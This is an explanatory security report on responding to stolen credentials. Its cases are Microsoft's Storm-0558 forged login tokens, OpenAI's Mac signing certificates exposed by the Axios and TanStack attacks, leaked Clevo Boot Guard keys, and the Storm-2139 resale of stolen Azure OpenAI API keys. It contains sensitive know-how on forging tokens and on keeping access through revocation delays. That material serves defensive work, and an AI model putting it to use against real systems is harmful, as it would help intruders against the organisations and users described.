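Malware still running on a machine can steal any new credentials that arrive there. When run on a personal computer instead of in a pipeline, the malicious Trivy installed a second program that stayed on the machine and checked an outside server for instructions. A developer who replaced their keys before removing that program risked having the new ones stolen too. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes the security firm Sonatype, which advised LiteLLM's victims that rebuilding from a known clean state may be the safest course.

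Malware could also respond to a revocation by destroying data. It can keep testing a stolen token and start deleting files once a service rejects the token. TeamPCP had destructive code, but its known trigger was a machine's location, not a revoked token. Help Net Security reports that the security firm Aikido found a component that wiped machines in Iran.

Disconnecting a machine from the network stops the malware from sending anything out, but it may not prevent this kind of sabotage, because a lost connection can look much like a refused token. Freezing the machine before revoking the token is safer. Staff can suspend a virtual machine in seconds, which also preserves its memory for investigators, and they can cut the power to a physical one.

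Attackers can use a copied token from their own computers until staff revoke it, so staff should delay revocation by minutes at most to freeze the infected machines. If they cannot freeze every machine in that time, they should usually revoke the token anyway and rely on backups that the infected machines cannot reach.

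## Microsoft's stolen token-signing key, 2023

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of senior US officials using tokens it had forged with a signing key stolen from Microsoft. The attackers at Cloudflare and Trivy, by contrast, used credentials issued in the normal way. The fullest account of the Microsoft intrusion is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government officials and industry experts, which consulted 20 organisations, including Microsoft.

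Storm-0558 entered mailboxes at 22 organisations, along with 503 personal accounts linked to them. The victims included Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary; Nicholas Burns, then ambassador to China; and Congressman Don Bacon. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The board describes Storm-0558 as a spying operation tied to the Chinese government. The group could have opened almost any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, but Microsoft believes the group kept the number of targets small to avoid detection.

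### Forging a login

A forger with the stolen key can write a token that names any user, sign it and send it to the mail service, which finds the signature valid and opens the mailbox. Only the login system checks passwords, and the forger never contacts it. If the user changes their password, the forger can write another token in their name and the mail service will accept it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help either, as the SolarWinds intrusions had already shown.

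Microsoft nevertheless emailed Bacon to tell him to change his password. He thought the message might be a fraud, so he changed the password without using its link. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft gave him no other advice on protecting the account. Microsoft began notifying individuals around 4 July, a day after it finished blocking the stolen key, so the new password probably came too late even if it could have helped.

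Storm-0558 also found a way to turn a forged token into genuine ones. Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) describes how the group used a forged token to enter Outlook on the web, which then issued it a real token for the mail system. Because of a design flaw, the group could present that token to get another. Retiring the signing key would not necessarily have invalidated these tokens, because Microsoft's system had issued them.

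### Why a key from 2016 still worked

Microsoft has separate login systems for consumer accounts and for organisations, each with its own signing keys. The stolen key belonged to the consumer system. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021.

Staff rotated the consumer keys by hand and infrequently, then stopped altogether in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. Microsoft had automated rotation for organisations' keys and planned to do the same for consumer keys, but had not done so by 2023. It also had no alert for old keys that were still active. By the time of the attack, Microsoft described the 2016 key as inactive, meaning that its login system no longer signed tokens with it. But the services that checked tokens still accepted those signed with the key.

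A consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces the failure to September 2018, when the company began publishing the public keys of both login systems in one place, for applications that served both kinds of customer. A service that used the combined list had to check two things:

- The token's signature is valid.
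- The key that signed it belongs to the login system responsible for the account that the token names.

Microsoft's software library did the first check but left the second to the programmer. When developers switched the mail system to the combined list in 2022, they assumed the library did both. From then on, the mail system accepted tokens for government and company accounts even if a consumer key had signed them.

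If Storm-0558 took the key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, it gained access to many more mailboxes a year later without stealing anything else. An organisation that learns of an old theft therefore needs to check which systems accept the key now, as well as which accepted it when it was stolen. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the key could also have given access to applications other than email that relied on Microsoft's logins, although Microsoft found no sign that the group had tried this.

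### The State Department's alert

On 16 June 2023 security staff at the State Department received several alerts from a rule they had named "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule checked a log of every mailbox access for applications behaving unusually. It had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

The log came only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. Microsoft could switch it on for them after the attack but could not recreate the missing months of records. The Commerce Department first heard that the group had accessed its data on 21 June. Audit records that Microsoft supplied later showed access on 6 June.

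For ten days Microsoft assumed that the group was stealing passwords or genuine tokens, probably from infected devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent the first two days of its investigation collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could but learned nothing useful from them.

Microsoft's analysts then noticed that the login system had no record of issuing the tokens in use on the mail system. They first suspected that the group had stolen a key for organisations' accounts, then found that the signatures came from a consumer key. No Microsoft system signs organisations' tokens with a consumer key, so the analysts could find the group's requests by searching for tokens signed that way. After Microsoft retired the key, any further attempt to use it also had to be hostile.

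### Comparing tokens accepted with tokens issued

Any organisation can look for forgeries this way if it keeps the right records. Let *I* be the set of tokens that the login system issued and *A* the set that its services accepted. Every token in *A* should also be in *I*, so the suspicious ones are those in *A* but not in *I*. In this invented example, each token has a serial number:

| Token | Login system's record | Mail service's record | Likely explanation |
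|---|---|---|---|
| 5001 | Issued to Ana | Accepted for Ana | Genuine |
| 5002 | Issued to Ben | None | Genuine but unused |
| 5003 | None | Accepted for Carla | Forged, or a gap in the login records |
| 5004 | Issued to Dev | Accepted for Carla | Forged with a copied serial number |

The last row is included because a forger can also choose the serial number, so investigators have to compare the user and the times too. Missing records also cause false alarms, and an organisation that sees many false alarms may start to ignore the results.

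If the comparison runs once an hour, a forger may have most of an hour to read email. A service can instead block the forgery by looking up each token before accepting it. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Google redesigned its identity system to do this wherever possible after Chinese attackers broke into the company in 2009. Google has linked Storm-0558 to the group behind that attack. But this method requires the central lookup that self-contained tokens were designed to avoid, and it doesn't work for outside companies' services that rely on a cloud provider's logins.

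Some providers use a simpler method and put proprietary data in their tokens. A token without that data can't have come from their own software. The board recommends this only as an extra way to detect forgeries, since a careful forger may notice the data and copy it.

### Retiring the stolen key

Microsoft's analysis gives four dates for the shutdown in 2023:

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Outlook on the web stops renewing tokens through the flawed feature |
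| 27 June | Outlook on the web rejects tokens signed with the stolen key |
| 29 June | Microsoft finishes replacing the key and revokes every consumer signing key that was valid during the incident |
| 3 July | Microsoft blocks the key for all affected consumer customers, which stops tokens made earlier |

The last step came 17 days after the State Department's report. The Cyber Safety Review Board says in one place that Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, which is hard to reconcile with the Board's account of the investigation, in which Microsoft identified the key on 26 June.

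Replacing the key at the login system does not stop a forger while other services still trust the old public key. A service that refreshes its stored list of public keys once a day may accept forgeries for up to 24 hours after the issuer removes the key. Services may also store their past approvals of tokens. Microsoft cleared this kind of stored data across its systems to invalidate everything derived from the stolen key.

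Waiting for tokens to expire does not lock out an intruder who has the signing key. A stolen genuine token may last only an hour, but the intruder can set the expiry time on forged tokens and make new ones when they run out.

Retiring a key also invalidates the genuine tokens signed with it. But Microsoft's login system had already stopped signing with the 2016 key, so retiring that key alone should have logged out hardly anyone. Revoking the other consumer keys probably caused more disruption.

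Retiring a key takes longer when other people's devices do the checking. In late 2026 Microsoft had to withdraw trust from eMudhra, a company that issued certificates used to confirm the identity of websites, after some of its keys were compromised. Microsoft (2026) set out a different schedule for each product. Its Edge browser checks for changes every ten hours and shortly after it starts. Windows devices that can reach Microsoft's update service receive the changes automatically, but those that can't needed a separate update, which someone presumably had to install. An AI lab that signs tokens only for its own services has a much easier job, provided it knows which services check them.

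### How the key left Microsoft

In September 2023 Microsoft gave a probable explanation for the theft. Its consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory. The company wrote that the snapshot contained the signing key because of a software fault, and that staff moved the snapshot to a less protected network to investigate the crash. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that network.

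Microsoft had no logs showing that the group took the snapshot, because it had not kept them long enough. In a correction added on 12 March 2024, it acknowledged that it had never found a snapshot containing the key. The software fault had affected whether a snapshot could leave the protected network, but had no bearing on the key's presence in it. Microsoft's leading hypothesis was still a leak of this kind.

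The Cyber Safety Review Board objected to the snapshot theory and to how long Microsoft took to correct it. Microsoft realised soon after publication that its account was inaccurate and told the board so in November, but at one point it called the errors "not material". It published the correction only after the board had questioned it repeatedly. Lawfare, a law and national security publication, thought the evidence had reduced the theory from "most probable" to "theoretically possible".

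The engineer's compromised account may explain how Storm-0558 got the key. The engineer had worked for Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then gave the engineer credentials for its corporate network, and the group used that access between April and August 2021 to view documents about identity systems. Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting this intrusion to the stolen key, but it knows of no other intrusion by the same group.

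Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer powerful enough to break the encryption. A leak through ordinary carelessness is much more plausible than either, and in June and July 2026 intruders found a signing key that had been left accessible on OpenAI's research network. In April 2025, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) still referred to "attack vectors that we suspect" the group had used.

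### What Microsoft could claim about eviction

In July 2023, Microsoft cited Storm-0558's move to other techniques as evidence that the group was "not able to utilize or access any signing keys". The move is good evidence that the stolen key no longer worked, especially since Microsoft also saw the group try and fail to make new tokens. It is weaker evidence that the group had no other key. Storm-0558 might well have saved a spare key for a better target, since it had already been selective about which mailboxes it opened.

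The mass revocation is more convincing. Microsoft revoked all the consumer keys valid during the incident, and the Cyber Safety Review Board records that Microsoft replaced keys for organisations too. Once services stopped trusting those keys, any copies the group had made were useless, and Microsoft could reasonably say so without knowing how the group had obtained them.

Microsoft had less basis for saying that the group could not steal one of the new keys. It issued them from a more isolated system, which would prevent another theft if the group had taken the old key through the old system. The change might not prevent a theft through a corrupt employee, or through a compromised machine with access to both systems. The board considers an unexplained theft far more serious than an explained one because the victim can't tell whether it has fixed the weakness.

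Microsoft's investigation partly addressed this. For each of the 46 hypotheses, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen in the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did. This approach lets a company close a possible route without knowing whether the thief used it, but it misses any route that isn't on the list. Microsoft was still working through its list nine months after discovering the intrusion.

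Older logs might have settled the matter. The board recommends keeping records of access to a signing key for as long as the key is in use and at least two years after it expires. Microsoft now requires security logs to be kept for two years. If that policy had already been in place, its logs in June 2023 would have gone back to June 2021, covering the later part of the engineer's compromise but not the crash in April 2021. The board's rule would require about 25 months of logs for a key used for only one month, and would have required at least nine years for the 2016 key.

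### Hardware security modules and automatic rotation

A hardware security module signs tokens without releasing the private key, so the key never enters the login server's memory and can't appear in a snapshot of it. If Microsoft's snapshot theory is right, a module would have prevented the theft.

Microsoft has since adopted such modules. TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* quotes its 2024 announcement that it was using them to generate, store and automatically rotate its token-signing keys for both login systems. By April 2025 it had also moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which are designed so that even the computers hosting them can't read their memory. By November 2025 it had done the same for about 95% of the signing machines used for organisations' accounts. It also reported that standard libraries were checking more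 than 94% of the tokens in its internal systems, which should make programmers less likely to leave out a check.

These are large improvements, but the percentages don't measure how much the remaining machines can do. An unprotected machine that can sign for every customer matters far more than one that can sign only for a test system. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) also reports a figure of 98.7% for isolating credentials that could let an intruder move from one part of the company's systems to another.

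The Cyber Safety Review Board accepted that traditional hardware security modules may not be practical at the largest scale. One difficulty is delay, because a busy login service needs many signatures and a separate device has to answer every request. Microsoft has begun building security chips into its cloud servers partly to remove that delay, and its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists them among the protections for its cloud and AI customers.

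Automatic rotation protects against a key that has already leaked. If Storm-0558 took the key in August 2021, at the end of the engineer's compromise, monthly rotation would have made it useless by September, about 20 months before its first known use. This assumes that services stop accepting old keys after each rotation, which they had not done with the 2016 key.

Neither protection is enough against an intruder who controls the login server and can request signatures from the module. Rotation doesn't shut the intruder out, because the server has permission to use the new key too. Defenders should therefore remove the intruder from the server before creating a new key. They should then retire the old one, even though it never left the module, to invalidate any forged tokens the intruder has saved.

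Defenders can look for this abuse by comparing the module's records with the login system's. If the module made 1,000,400 signatures in a day and the login system recorded 1,000,000 new tokens, 400 signatures are unexplained. This comparison fails if the intruder makes the login system issue the tokens, because they will then appear in both records. Comparing accepted tokens with issued ones fails for the same reason. Investigators would then have to look for tokens with no matching login, using login records that the intruder could not alter.

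Providers can also limit what a single signature or key allows its holder to do. The board reports that in Amazon's cloud, customers' programs sign each request separately, and the signature authorises only that action. Oracle's cloud gives each customer a separate pair of keys, so a thief who copied one key would gain access to only one customer. But an intruder on a server that can request signatures for all customers could still impersonate any of them.

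## OpenAI's software-signing certificates, 2026

Retiring a key that signs software can disrupt users more than retiring one that signs login tokens, because their computers may block the developer's genuine programs along with any forgeries. In spring 2026 OpenAI twice replaced the certificate for its Mac applications because attackers might have stolen the signing key. Both times it gave users about a month to update before the old certificate was due to stop working.

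### The Axios compromise

Axios is a free library that JavaScript programs use to send web requests. On 31 March, attackers who had taken over a maintainer's account published two malicious versions of it within 39 minutes, according to Clubic's *Utilisateurs Mac* (2026). Both installed a program that let the attackers control the machine remotely. *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), from the unrelated news site Axios, reports that Google linked the campaign to a North Korean group.

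OpenAI disclosed its own exposure on 10 April. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) traces it to a GitHub workflow that signed the Mac versions of ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and the coding tool Codex. The workflow downloaded and ran one of the malicious Axios versions while it had access to the signing certificate. OpenAI had specified a component by a movable tag, as many of Trivy's users had, and had set no minimum age for new packages. The security firm Sonatype flagged the malware four minutes after publication, Clubic reports, so even a one-day wait would probably have kept it out.

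OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably failed to steal the certificate, based on when the malware ran, when the workflow received the certificate and the order of the steps. It did not publish the timings. Clubic reports that the malware could install itself in 1.1 seconds and then erase its traces. OpenAI also found no sign of misuse, but a thief could have saved the key for later. Because it could not rule out theft, OpenAI treated the certificate as compromised.

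### How a Mac checks an application

Apple's *TN3161*, a technical note for developers, describes a certificate as Apple's statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular developer. The developer signs with the matching private key, not with the certificate. Many people, including OpenAI, use "certificate" to mean the certificate and private key together, but the theft OpenAI feared was of the private key.

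An application distributed outside Apple's App Store normally goes through four steps:

1. The developer signs it.
2. Apple's time server adds a trusted timestamp, which records when the developer signed.
3. Apple scans the application for known malware. If it finds none, it issues a ticket, which the developer usually attaches to the application. Apple calls this notarization.
4. On the user's Mac, a program called Gatekeeper checks the signature and the ticket. It also checks that the developer's certificate leads back to Apple's own root certificate, which every Mac trusts from the start. A key or system from which all other trust derives is a root of trust.

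Apple's *App code signing process in macOS* explains that the signature shows nobody has altered the application since the developer signed it, while the ticket shows that Apple has examined a copy.

Forging an application also differs from forging a login token, as Storm-0558 did.

| | Login token | Signed application |
|---|---|---|
| What a forgery does | Opens someone's account | Runs the forger's program on someone's computer |
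| What the forger must do | Send it to the service | Get the victim to install it |
| What checks it | Online services | Each user's computer |
| How long a genuine one should work | Often an hour | Years |
| What users must do if the issuer retires the key | Log in again | Install a newly signed copy |

Apple lets an application keep working after the developer's certificate expires, because people expect to use it for years. The Mac uses the timestamp to check that the certificate was valid on the day of signing. Revoking the certificate overrides this protection, according to a passage the software developer Tsai quotes in *Mac Code Signing at 20*. Apple's *Developer ID certificates* states that users can no longer install an application signed with a revoked certificate, or open it if it is already installed.

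Revoking the certificate blocks genuine copies of ChatGPT along with any forgeries. It blocks even a copy with a trusted timestamp from January 2026, which must be older than the Axios attack.

### Why OpenAI waited until 8 May

OpenAI released newly signed versions and set 8 May as the date for revoking the old certificate, 28 days after the announcement and 38 days after the exposure. Revoking it immediately would have blocked genuine applications on the Macs of everyone who had not yet updated. Those users would have had to download a new copy, because an application that cannot open cannot update itself. The delay gave a thief, if there was one, several more weeks to sign malware as OpenAI.

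OpenAI's main safeguard was to have Apple refuse to notarize any more software signed with the old certificate. The refusal had to apply to the certificate and not just to OpenAI's account, because Apple lets anyone in the distribution chain submit an application. A forgery would then have no notarization ticket, and Gatekeeper would block it unless the user deliberately overrode the warning. OpenAI also checked every past notarization made with the certificate and found only its own software. OpenAI and its partners were watching for misuse, and OpenAI promised to revoke the certificate sooner if they found any.

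Clubic objected that an exposed certificate remains open to attack at any moment until its owner revokes it. In a published explanation not written as a reply to Clubic, OpenAI said it was waiting to revoke the certificate so as to limit disruption and let the applications update through their built-in updaters. It relied on the notarization block in the meantime.

I'm inclined to side with OpenAI here, but only because Apple was blocking everything signed with OpenAI's old certificate, whatever Apple's malware scan found. The scan is fallible, and 9to5Mac reports that researchers found password-stealing malware that Apple had notarized. With that block in place, the remaining danger was that a user would ignore the warning.

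Four weeks may still have been longer than necessary. Suppose a million Macs have the old version, and half of those that still have it update each week:

| Revocation after | Macs blocked |
|---|---|
| 0 weeks | 1,000,000 |
| 1 week | 500,000 |
| 2 weeks | 250,000 |
| 4 weeks | 62,500 |

The first two weeks of waiting spare 750,000 users and the next two spare only 187,500, although a thief has the same amount of time in each period. Judging the date properly would require the actual update rate, which OpenAI did not publish.

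### Genuine applications in the Trash

heise online's *Alleged malware* describes how, after the deadline, macOS began warning users that old copies of OpenAI's applications contained malware and moving them to the Trash. Some users saw the warning without opening anything, for instance just after a restart. heise's staff reproduced the problem with Atlas. Newly signed versions kept working.

OpenAI had warned that old versions "may not be functional", but its explanation for the delay mentioned only new downloads and first-time launches. Installed copies were affected more severely than this explanation suggested, though the effect was consistent with Apple's rule. Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI-Apps auf dem Mac* criticizes the macOS message for not properly distinguishing malware from a revoked signature. The wording probably reflects the usual reason for a revocation. Apple's *Protecting against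 malware in macOS* lists revoking the developer's certificate among the steps Apple may take when it discovers malware.

A false malware warning may teach people to ignore real ones, and it sends them looking for a new download. Fraudsters can exploit people's search for a download without a signing key. In August 2026, criminals used fake Codex pages to trick Mac users into pasting harmful commands, according to TechRadar's *Some Mac users think they're installing OpenAI Codex*.

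Revoking a certificate without notice can stop legitimate software from working, as happened to HP in October 2020. The company told The Register, in a statement quoted by Intego, that it had unintentionally revoked credentials for some older Mac printer drivers. Users could not print, and the warnings implied that HP's software was malicious. One customer quoted in *HP Printer Driver Certificate Revoked* (Tsai, 2020) was sent to HP by Apple but could not reach anyone there who could help. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why have my HP printers stopped working?* (2020) records that the revocation was undone on the night of 24–25 October, which was possible because HP had no stolen key to contain.

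### TanStack and the second replacement

On 13 May, five days after the first revocation date, OpenAI announced it was replacing its certificates again. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that malware in TanStack, a family of free JavaScript libraries, had infected two employees' devices. From there the attackers reached source code repositories that held signing certificates for OpenAI's Mac, Windows and iPhone applications. OpenAI confirmed that the attackers had stolen "limited credential material" from these repositories, but did not specify whether this material included the signing keys.

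The Mac certificate now at risk had replaced the one exposed in March. OpenAI had repaired the signing workflow but kept signing material in repositories that an infected employee device could open. After the Axios attack, it had begun requiring a minimum age for new packages, but the two infected devices had not yet received that setting, which would have kept the malware out.

OpenAI isolated the devices, ended login sessions and replaced every credential in the affected repositories. It again had new notarizations blocked, and it said it would revoke the Mac certificate on 12 June, 30 days after the announcement. It explained the delay in almost the same words as in April. The case for waiting was weaker in May, because OpenAI knew that attackers had taken something from the repositories, whereas in April it had reason to think the theft had failed.

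iPhone users did not have to do anything. Apple signs every App Store application again with its own credentials, so the developer's certificate needs to be valid only when the developer submits the application. OpenAI told Windows users that they had nothing to do either, but it gave no date for revoking the Windows certificate. Notarization is Apple's system, so blocking it does nothing against a forged Windows program.

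Some businesses allow only approved applications on their Macs. OpenAI advised them to update any rule that checks the certificate's fingerprint, a short code that identifies that exact certificate. Rules that check only OpenAI's Team ID, the identifier Apple assigns to a developer, could stay as they were. However, a forgery signed with the stolen key would carry the same Team ID.

### Keys fixed in hardware

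Revocation works only where software checks for it. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Tsai, 2026) reports that when Apple blocked eMudhra's compromised website certificates in October 2026, several command-line tools on Macs ignored the block because they used a separate list of trusted certificates. Apple can correct that list in an update, but some computers have a root of trust that nobody can update.

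Clevo makes laptops and firmware for several brands. Firmware is the software that starts a computer before its operating system. In October 2025, CERT/CC confirmed that Clevo had accidentally included private signing keys in a public firmware package (*Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard*, 2025). The keys were for Boot Guard, an Intel technology that checks the first firmware a computer runs. Binarly matched them to 15 firmware images, most of them for Gigabyte laptops (*Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices*, 2025).

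Boot Guard checks firmware in a chain. Code signed by Intel verifies a file called the Key Manifest, which is used to verify a second file, which is used to verify the first block of firmware. The computer recognises the right Key Manifest by a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from data. Matrosov and Pagani (2025) explain in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* that the manufacturer fuses this hash into the hardware and nobody can change it. Clevo can make a new key for future models, but existing machines will keep trusting the leaked one.

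An attacker still needs a way to write to the chip that stores the firmware, through physical access or another flaw. Malicious firmware on that chip can survive an operating system reinstall, so wiping the disk may not remove the intruder. CERT/CC reported that Clevo had withdrawn the package but had announced no remedy. CERT/CC advised owners to identify affected machines and watch for firmware changes. An owner who needs to trust Boot Guard again would have to replace the hardware.

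### Short-lived certificates and public logs

Apple's signing certificates typically last about a year, which gives a thief plenty of time to use a stolen key. Sigstore is a free service for signing software packages and other files, including AI models, without keeping a long-lived key. The build job creates a temporary key pair and proves its identity to Sigstore, which issues a certificate valid for about ten minutes. The job signs the package and discards the private key. A public log records the signature and its time, so anyone can later confirm that the certificate was valid when the job used it.

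A thief who copies the key an hour later gets nothing useful, but malware running inside the build job can use the key while it is still valid, as the TanStack attack showed. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud compromises the TanStack ecosystem* reports that the attackers triggered a run of TanStack's own workflow, obtained a valid short-lived publishing token and released 84 malicious versions. All had valid signed records of where they were built, and the records were accurate because TanStack's system had built the packages.

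Endor Labs blames a trust setting that covered the whole repository instead of one protected branch and one workflow. Limiting it to one branch alone might not have helped, because the build ran on the main branch, according to Patch Day Alert's *TanStack signed malware SLSA provenance*.

Public logs can expose such releases quickly if someone reads them. According to devtake's *TanStack npm supply chain postmortem*, an outside researcher reported the malicious versions after about 20 minutes, and TanStack admitted that it had not been monitoring its own releases.

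| Measure | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived certificate | Later use of a copied key | Signing by malware inside the build job |
| Public signing log | Unnoticed signing, if the owner watches the log and computers reject unlogged software | Harm before the owner reacts |
| Private key held in separate hardware or by Apple | Copying the key | Signature requests from a compromised build job |

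OpenAI could not simply switch its Mac applications to Sigstore, because Gatekeeper blocks certificates that Apple did not issue. But Apple offers developers a service that works like a hardware security module, and also supports keys stored on smart cards. Either would have prevented the malware of 31 March from stealing the key. OpenAI could then have checked what the workflow signed that day and, if it found nothing unexpected, might not have needed to revoke the certificate.

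## Stolen API keys and computing power: the Storm-2139 case

In 2024, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used stolen API keys to one of Microsoft's AI services for about seven weeks, selling access at the expense of the customers who owned the keys. This happened even though an API key should be easier to revoke than a software-signing certificate, because usually only the issuing service has to stop accepting it.

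### How the group sold access

The Azure OpenAI Service lets businesses use OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E, through Microsoft's cloud. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' API keys to make images that the service prohibits. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a federal court in Virginia, alleges that a group stole keys from several customers and made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

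Microsoft told the court that it did not know exactly how the group had obtained all the keys. It noted that developers sometimes leave keys in public source code, where thieves search for them automatically, and that at least one defendant had been active on a website trading in stolen data. In its public statement the same day, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, Microsoft was more definite, attributing the access to credentials "scraped from public sources". Each victim needed to know how its own keys had been taken, because replacing them would be enough only if no intruder was still in its systems.

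According to the complaint, a sale worked roughly like this:

1. The buyer typed a description of an image into a program called de3u.
2. The program sent the request to the group's proxy, a server that passes requests on.
3. The proxy forwarded the request to Microsoft's service with a stolen key attached.
4. The service accepted the key and made the image at the key owner's expense. The proxy saved a copy and sent the image to the buyer.

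Buyers didn't have to steal a key or write any code. The proxy could send requests to multiple customers' Azure services, so if one customer's key had been revoked, the proxy would presumably have switched buyers to another customer's key. An email to Microsoft's lawyers described one proxy with more than 3,500 users, but Microsoft published the email without vouching for its contents.

Microsoft monitors the service for harmful content, but three of the users it traced did not appear to have made anything prohibited. Content monitoring would not have caught them, so detection would have depended on their victims noticing unexplained usage.

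### What Microsoft shut down

Microsoft sued in December 2024. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records that a judge authorised Microsoft to seize a website it considered essential to the scheme. After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, members of the group began blaming each other, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. Others posted the lawyers' personal details online.

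In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing criminal referrals. It had dropped its civil claims against a fifth person, in Illinois, to avoid complications if prosecutors brought charges. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases up to June 2026, reports that the seizures cut off the group's revenue but mentions no judgment or arrest, though it reports arrests and prison sentences in other cases.

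Microsoft disabled the stolen keys around September 2024, before it sued, by invalidating and replacing the affected customers' credentials. It told the court that the abuse would otherwise have continued. The lawsuit probably made access harder to sell. Microsoft has not explained why the abuse lasted into September when it had noticed the first cases in July, but the group may have kept stealing new keys. Microsoft expected the group to resume if it obtained more keys. It also found that one defendant had adapted the proxy for Google's cloud, using what appeared to be stolen Google credentials.

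### What a stolen key is worth

Criminals have long used stolen cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency, and CISO2CISO describes the theft of AI access, or "LLMjacking", as a continuation of that practice. A thief with an API key can use a model at someone else's expense without having its weights.

*LLMjacking* (David, 2026) summarises a study by Google's threat researchers, who found victims with more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. Some victims' charges reached $1 million in total before anyone cut off the access. One reseller, Jet Night, offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, and Google believes it runs on stolen keys. A reseller would need about 1,670 subscriptions at that price to cover one day's charges of $100,000, but one using stolen keys doesn't pay them.

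Misuse of a single key can badly hurt a small company. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup* reports that someone misused a key to Gemini, Google's AI service, belonging to a team of three developers in Mexico, and ran up $82,314 in charges on 11 and 12 February 2026. The team normally spent $180 a month, so the bill equalled about 38 years of ordinary use. Google initially responded that customers are responsible for protecting their keys.

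Google's own design may have contributed to such thefts. Developers had long put keys for services such as Google Maps in public web pages, and TechRadar's *'$15K bill destroyed a solo developer’s startup'* notes that they were following Google's guidance. If someone later enabled Gemini in the same project, the public key could also give access to Gemini. Techzine reports that the security firm Truffle Security found 2,863 active public keys that worked with Gemini. As with Microsoft's 2016 signing key, an existing credential became more powerful. Google has since introduced measures to block leaked keys from accessing Gemini.

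### Why a deleted key keeps working

A large cloud provider checks credentials on many servers, and a deletion takes time to reach all of them. Until it does, a request made with the deleted credential may succeed or fail depending on which server handles it. Engineers call this eventual consistency.

Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* describes ten trials by the security firm Aikido. In each, the testers created a Google API key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The keys kept working for between 8 and 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. The success rate fell erratically. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. An attacker sending requests faster might have had some succeed even later.

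Kabinet's *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers* adds a few smaller tests, in which the tester disabled an account or removed its permissions instead of deleting a key.

| Credential or account | Action | How long access continued |
|---|---|---|
| Older Google API key | Deleted | 8 to 23 minutes |
| Newer Gemini API key | Deleted | About 1 minute |
| Google service account key | Deleted | About 5 seconds |
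| Amazon access key | Deleted | About 4 seconds |
| Microsoft Entra user | Disabled | About 14 seconds |
| Alibaba Cloud user | Denied all permissions | At least 6 seconds |

Leon takes the Amazon figure from another researcher, and the last two rows come from single tests, so the exact seconds don't mean much. But Google can revoke a service account key about 200 times faster than a typical older API key, which suggests that the longer delay is a design choice. When Aikido reported the delay, Google declined to fix it. Google tells customers on its website that a deleted key no longer works, and gives them no way to check. Leon advises them to assume that the key works for another 30 minutes.

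Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* explains that an intruder with administrator rights could detect a new restriction on Amazon's cloud and reverse it before it takes effect, even if the delay is only a few seconds. Leon reports that a deleted Amazon key could also be used to create new credentials during the delay. Defenders can prevent this by imposing the restriction from a higher-level account that the intruder cannot change. This may be impossible if the stolen key belongs to the top-level account itself, as it did in an intrusion that Datadog Security Labs' *Tales from the cloud trenches* describes.

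### Temporary credentials that outlive their key

Many cloud services let a program exchange a long-lived key for temporary credentials that last for minutes or hours. If the service checks the key only during the exchange, deleting the key has no effect on temporary credentials a thief already has. The owner has to cancel those credentials, or remove the permissions they rely on, to cut the thief off before they expire.

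Microsoft's Entra login system can cancel tokens early when an administrator disables an account. In Kabinet's test, a script using the disabled account re-enabled it, but Entra rejected the script's token about 25 seconds after the original command. The reversal still worked, and the user could run commands again after a wait. Defenders who disable an account therefore need to check later that it is still disabled.

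### Calculating the exposure

The time for which a thief can use a stolen key is:

exposure = time to detect + time to decide + time for revocation to spread + remaining life of tokens already issued

For a worst-case estimate, the last term should be a token's full lifetime, because the thief can obtain a new token just before revocation finishes spreading. If nobody can exchange the key for tokens, the term is zero.

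Suppose a thief steals a key that can start large jobs in a lab's cloud account and immediately rents 1,000 processors at $3 an hour each. The lab notices after six hours. Staff spend another hour finding which of their programs need the key, then revoke it. Revocation takes 15 minutes to spread, and temporary credentials last 12 hours.

6 h + 1 h + 0.25 h + 12 h = 19.25 h

At $3,000 an hour, the thief can spend $57,750. The lab could reduce this in several ways:

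| Change | Exposure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 h 15 min | $57,750 |
| Revocation spreads almost instantly | 19 h | $57,000 |
| The lab detects the theft in 10 minutes | 13 h 25 min | $40,250 |
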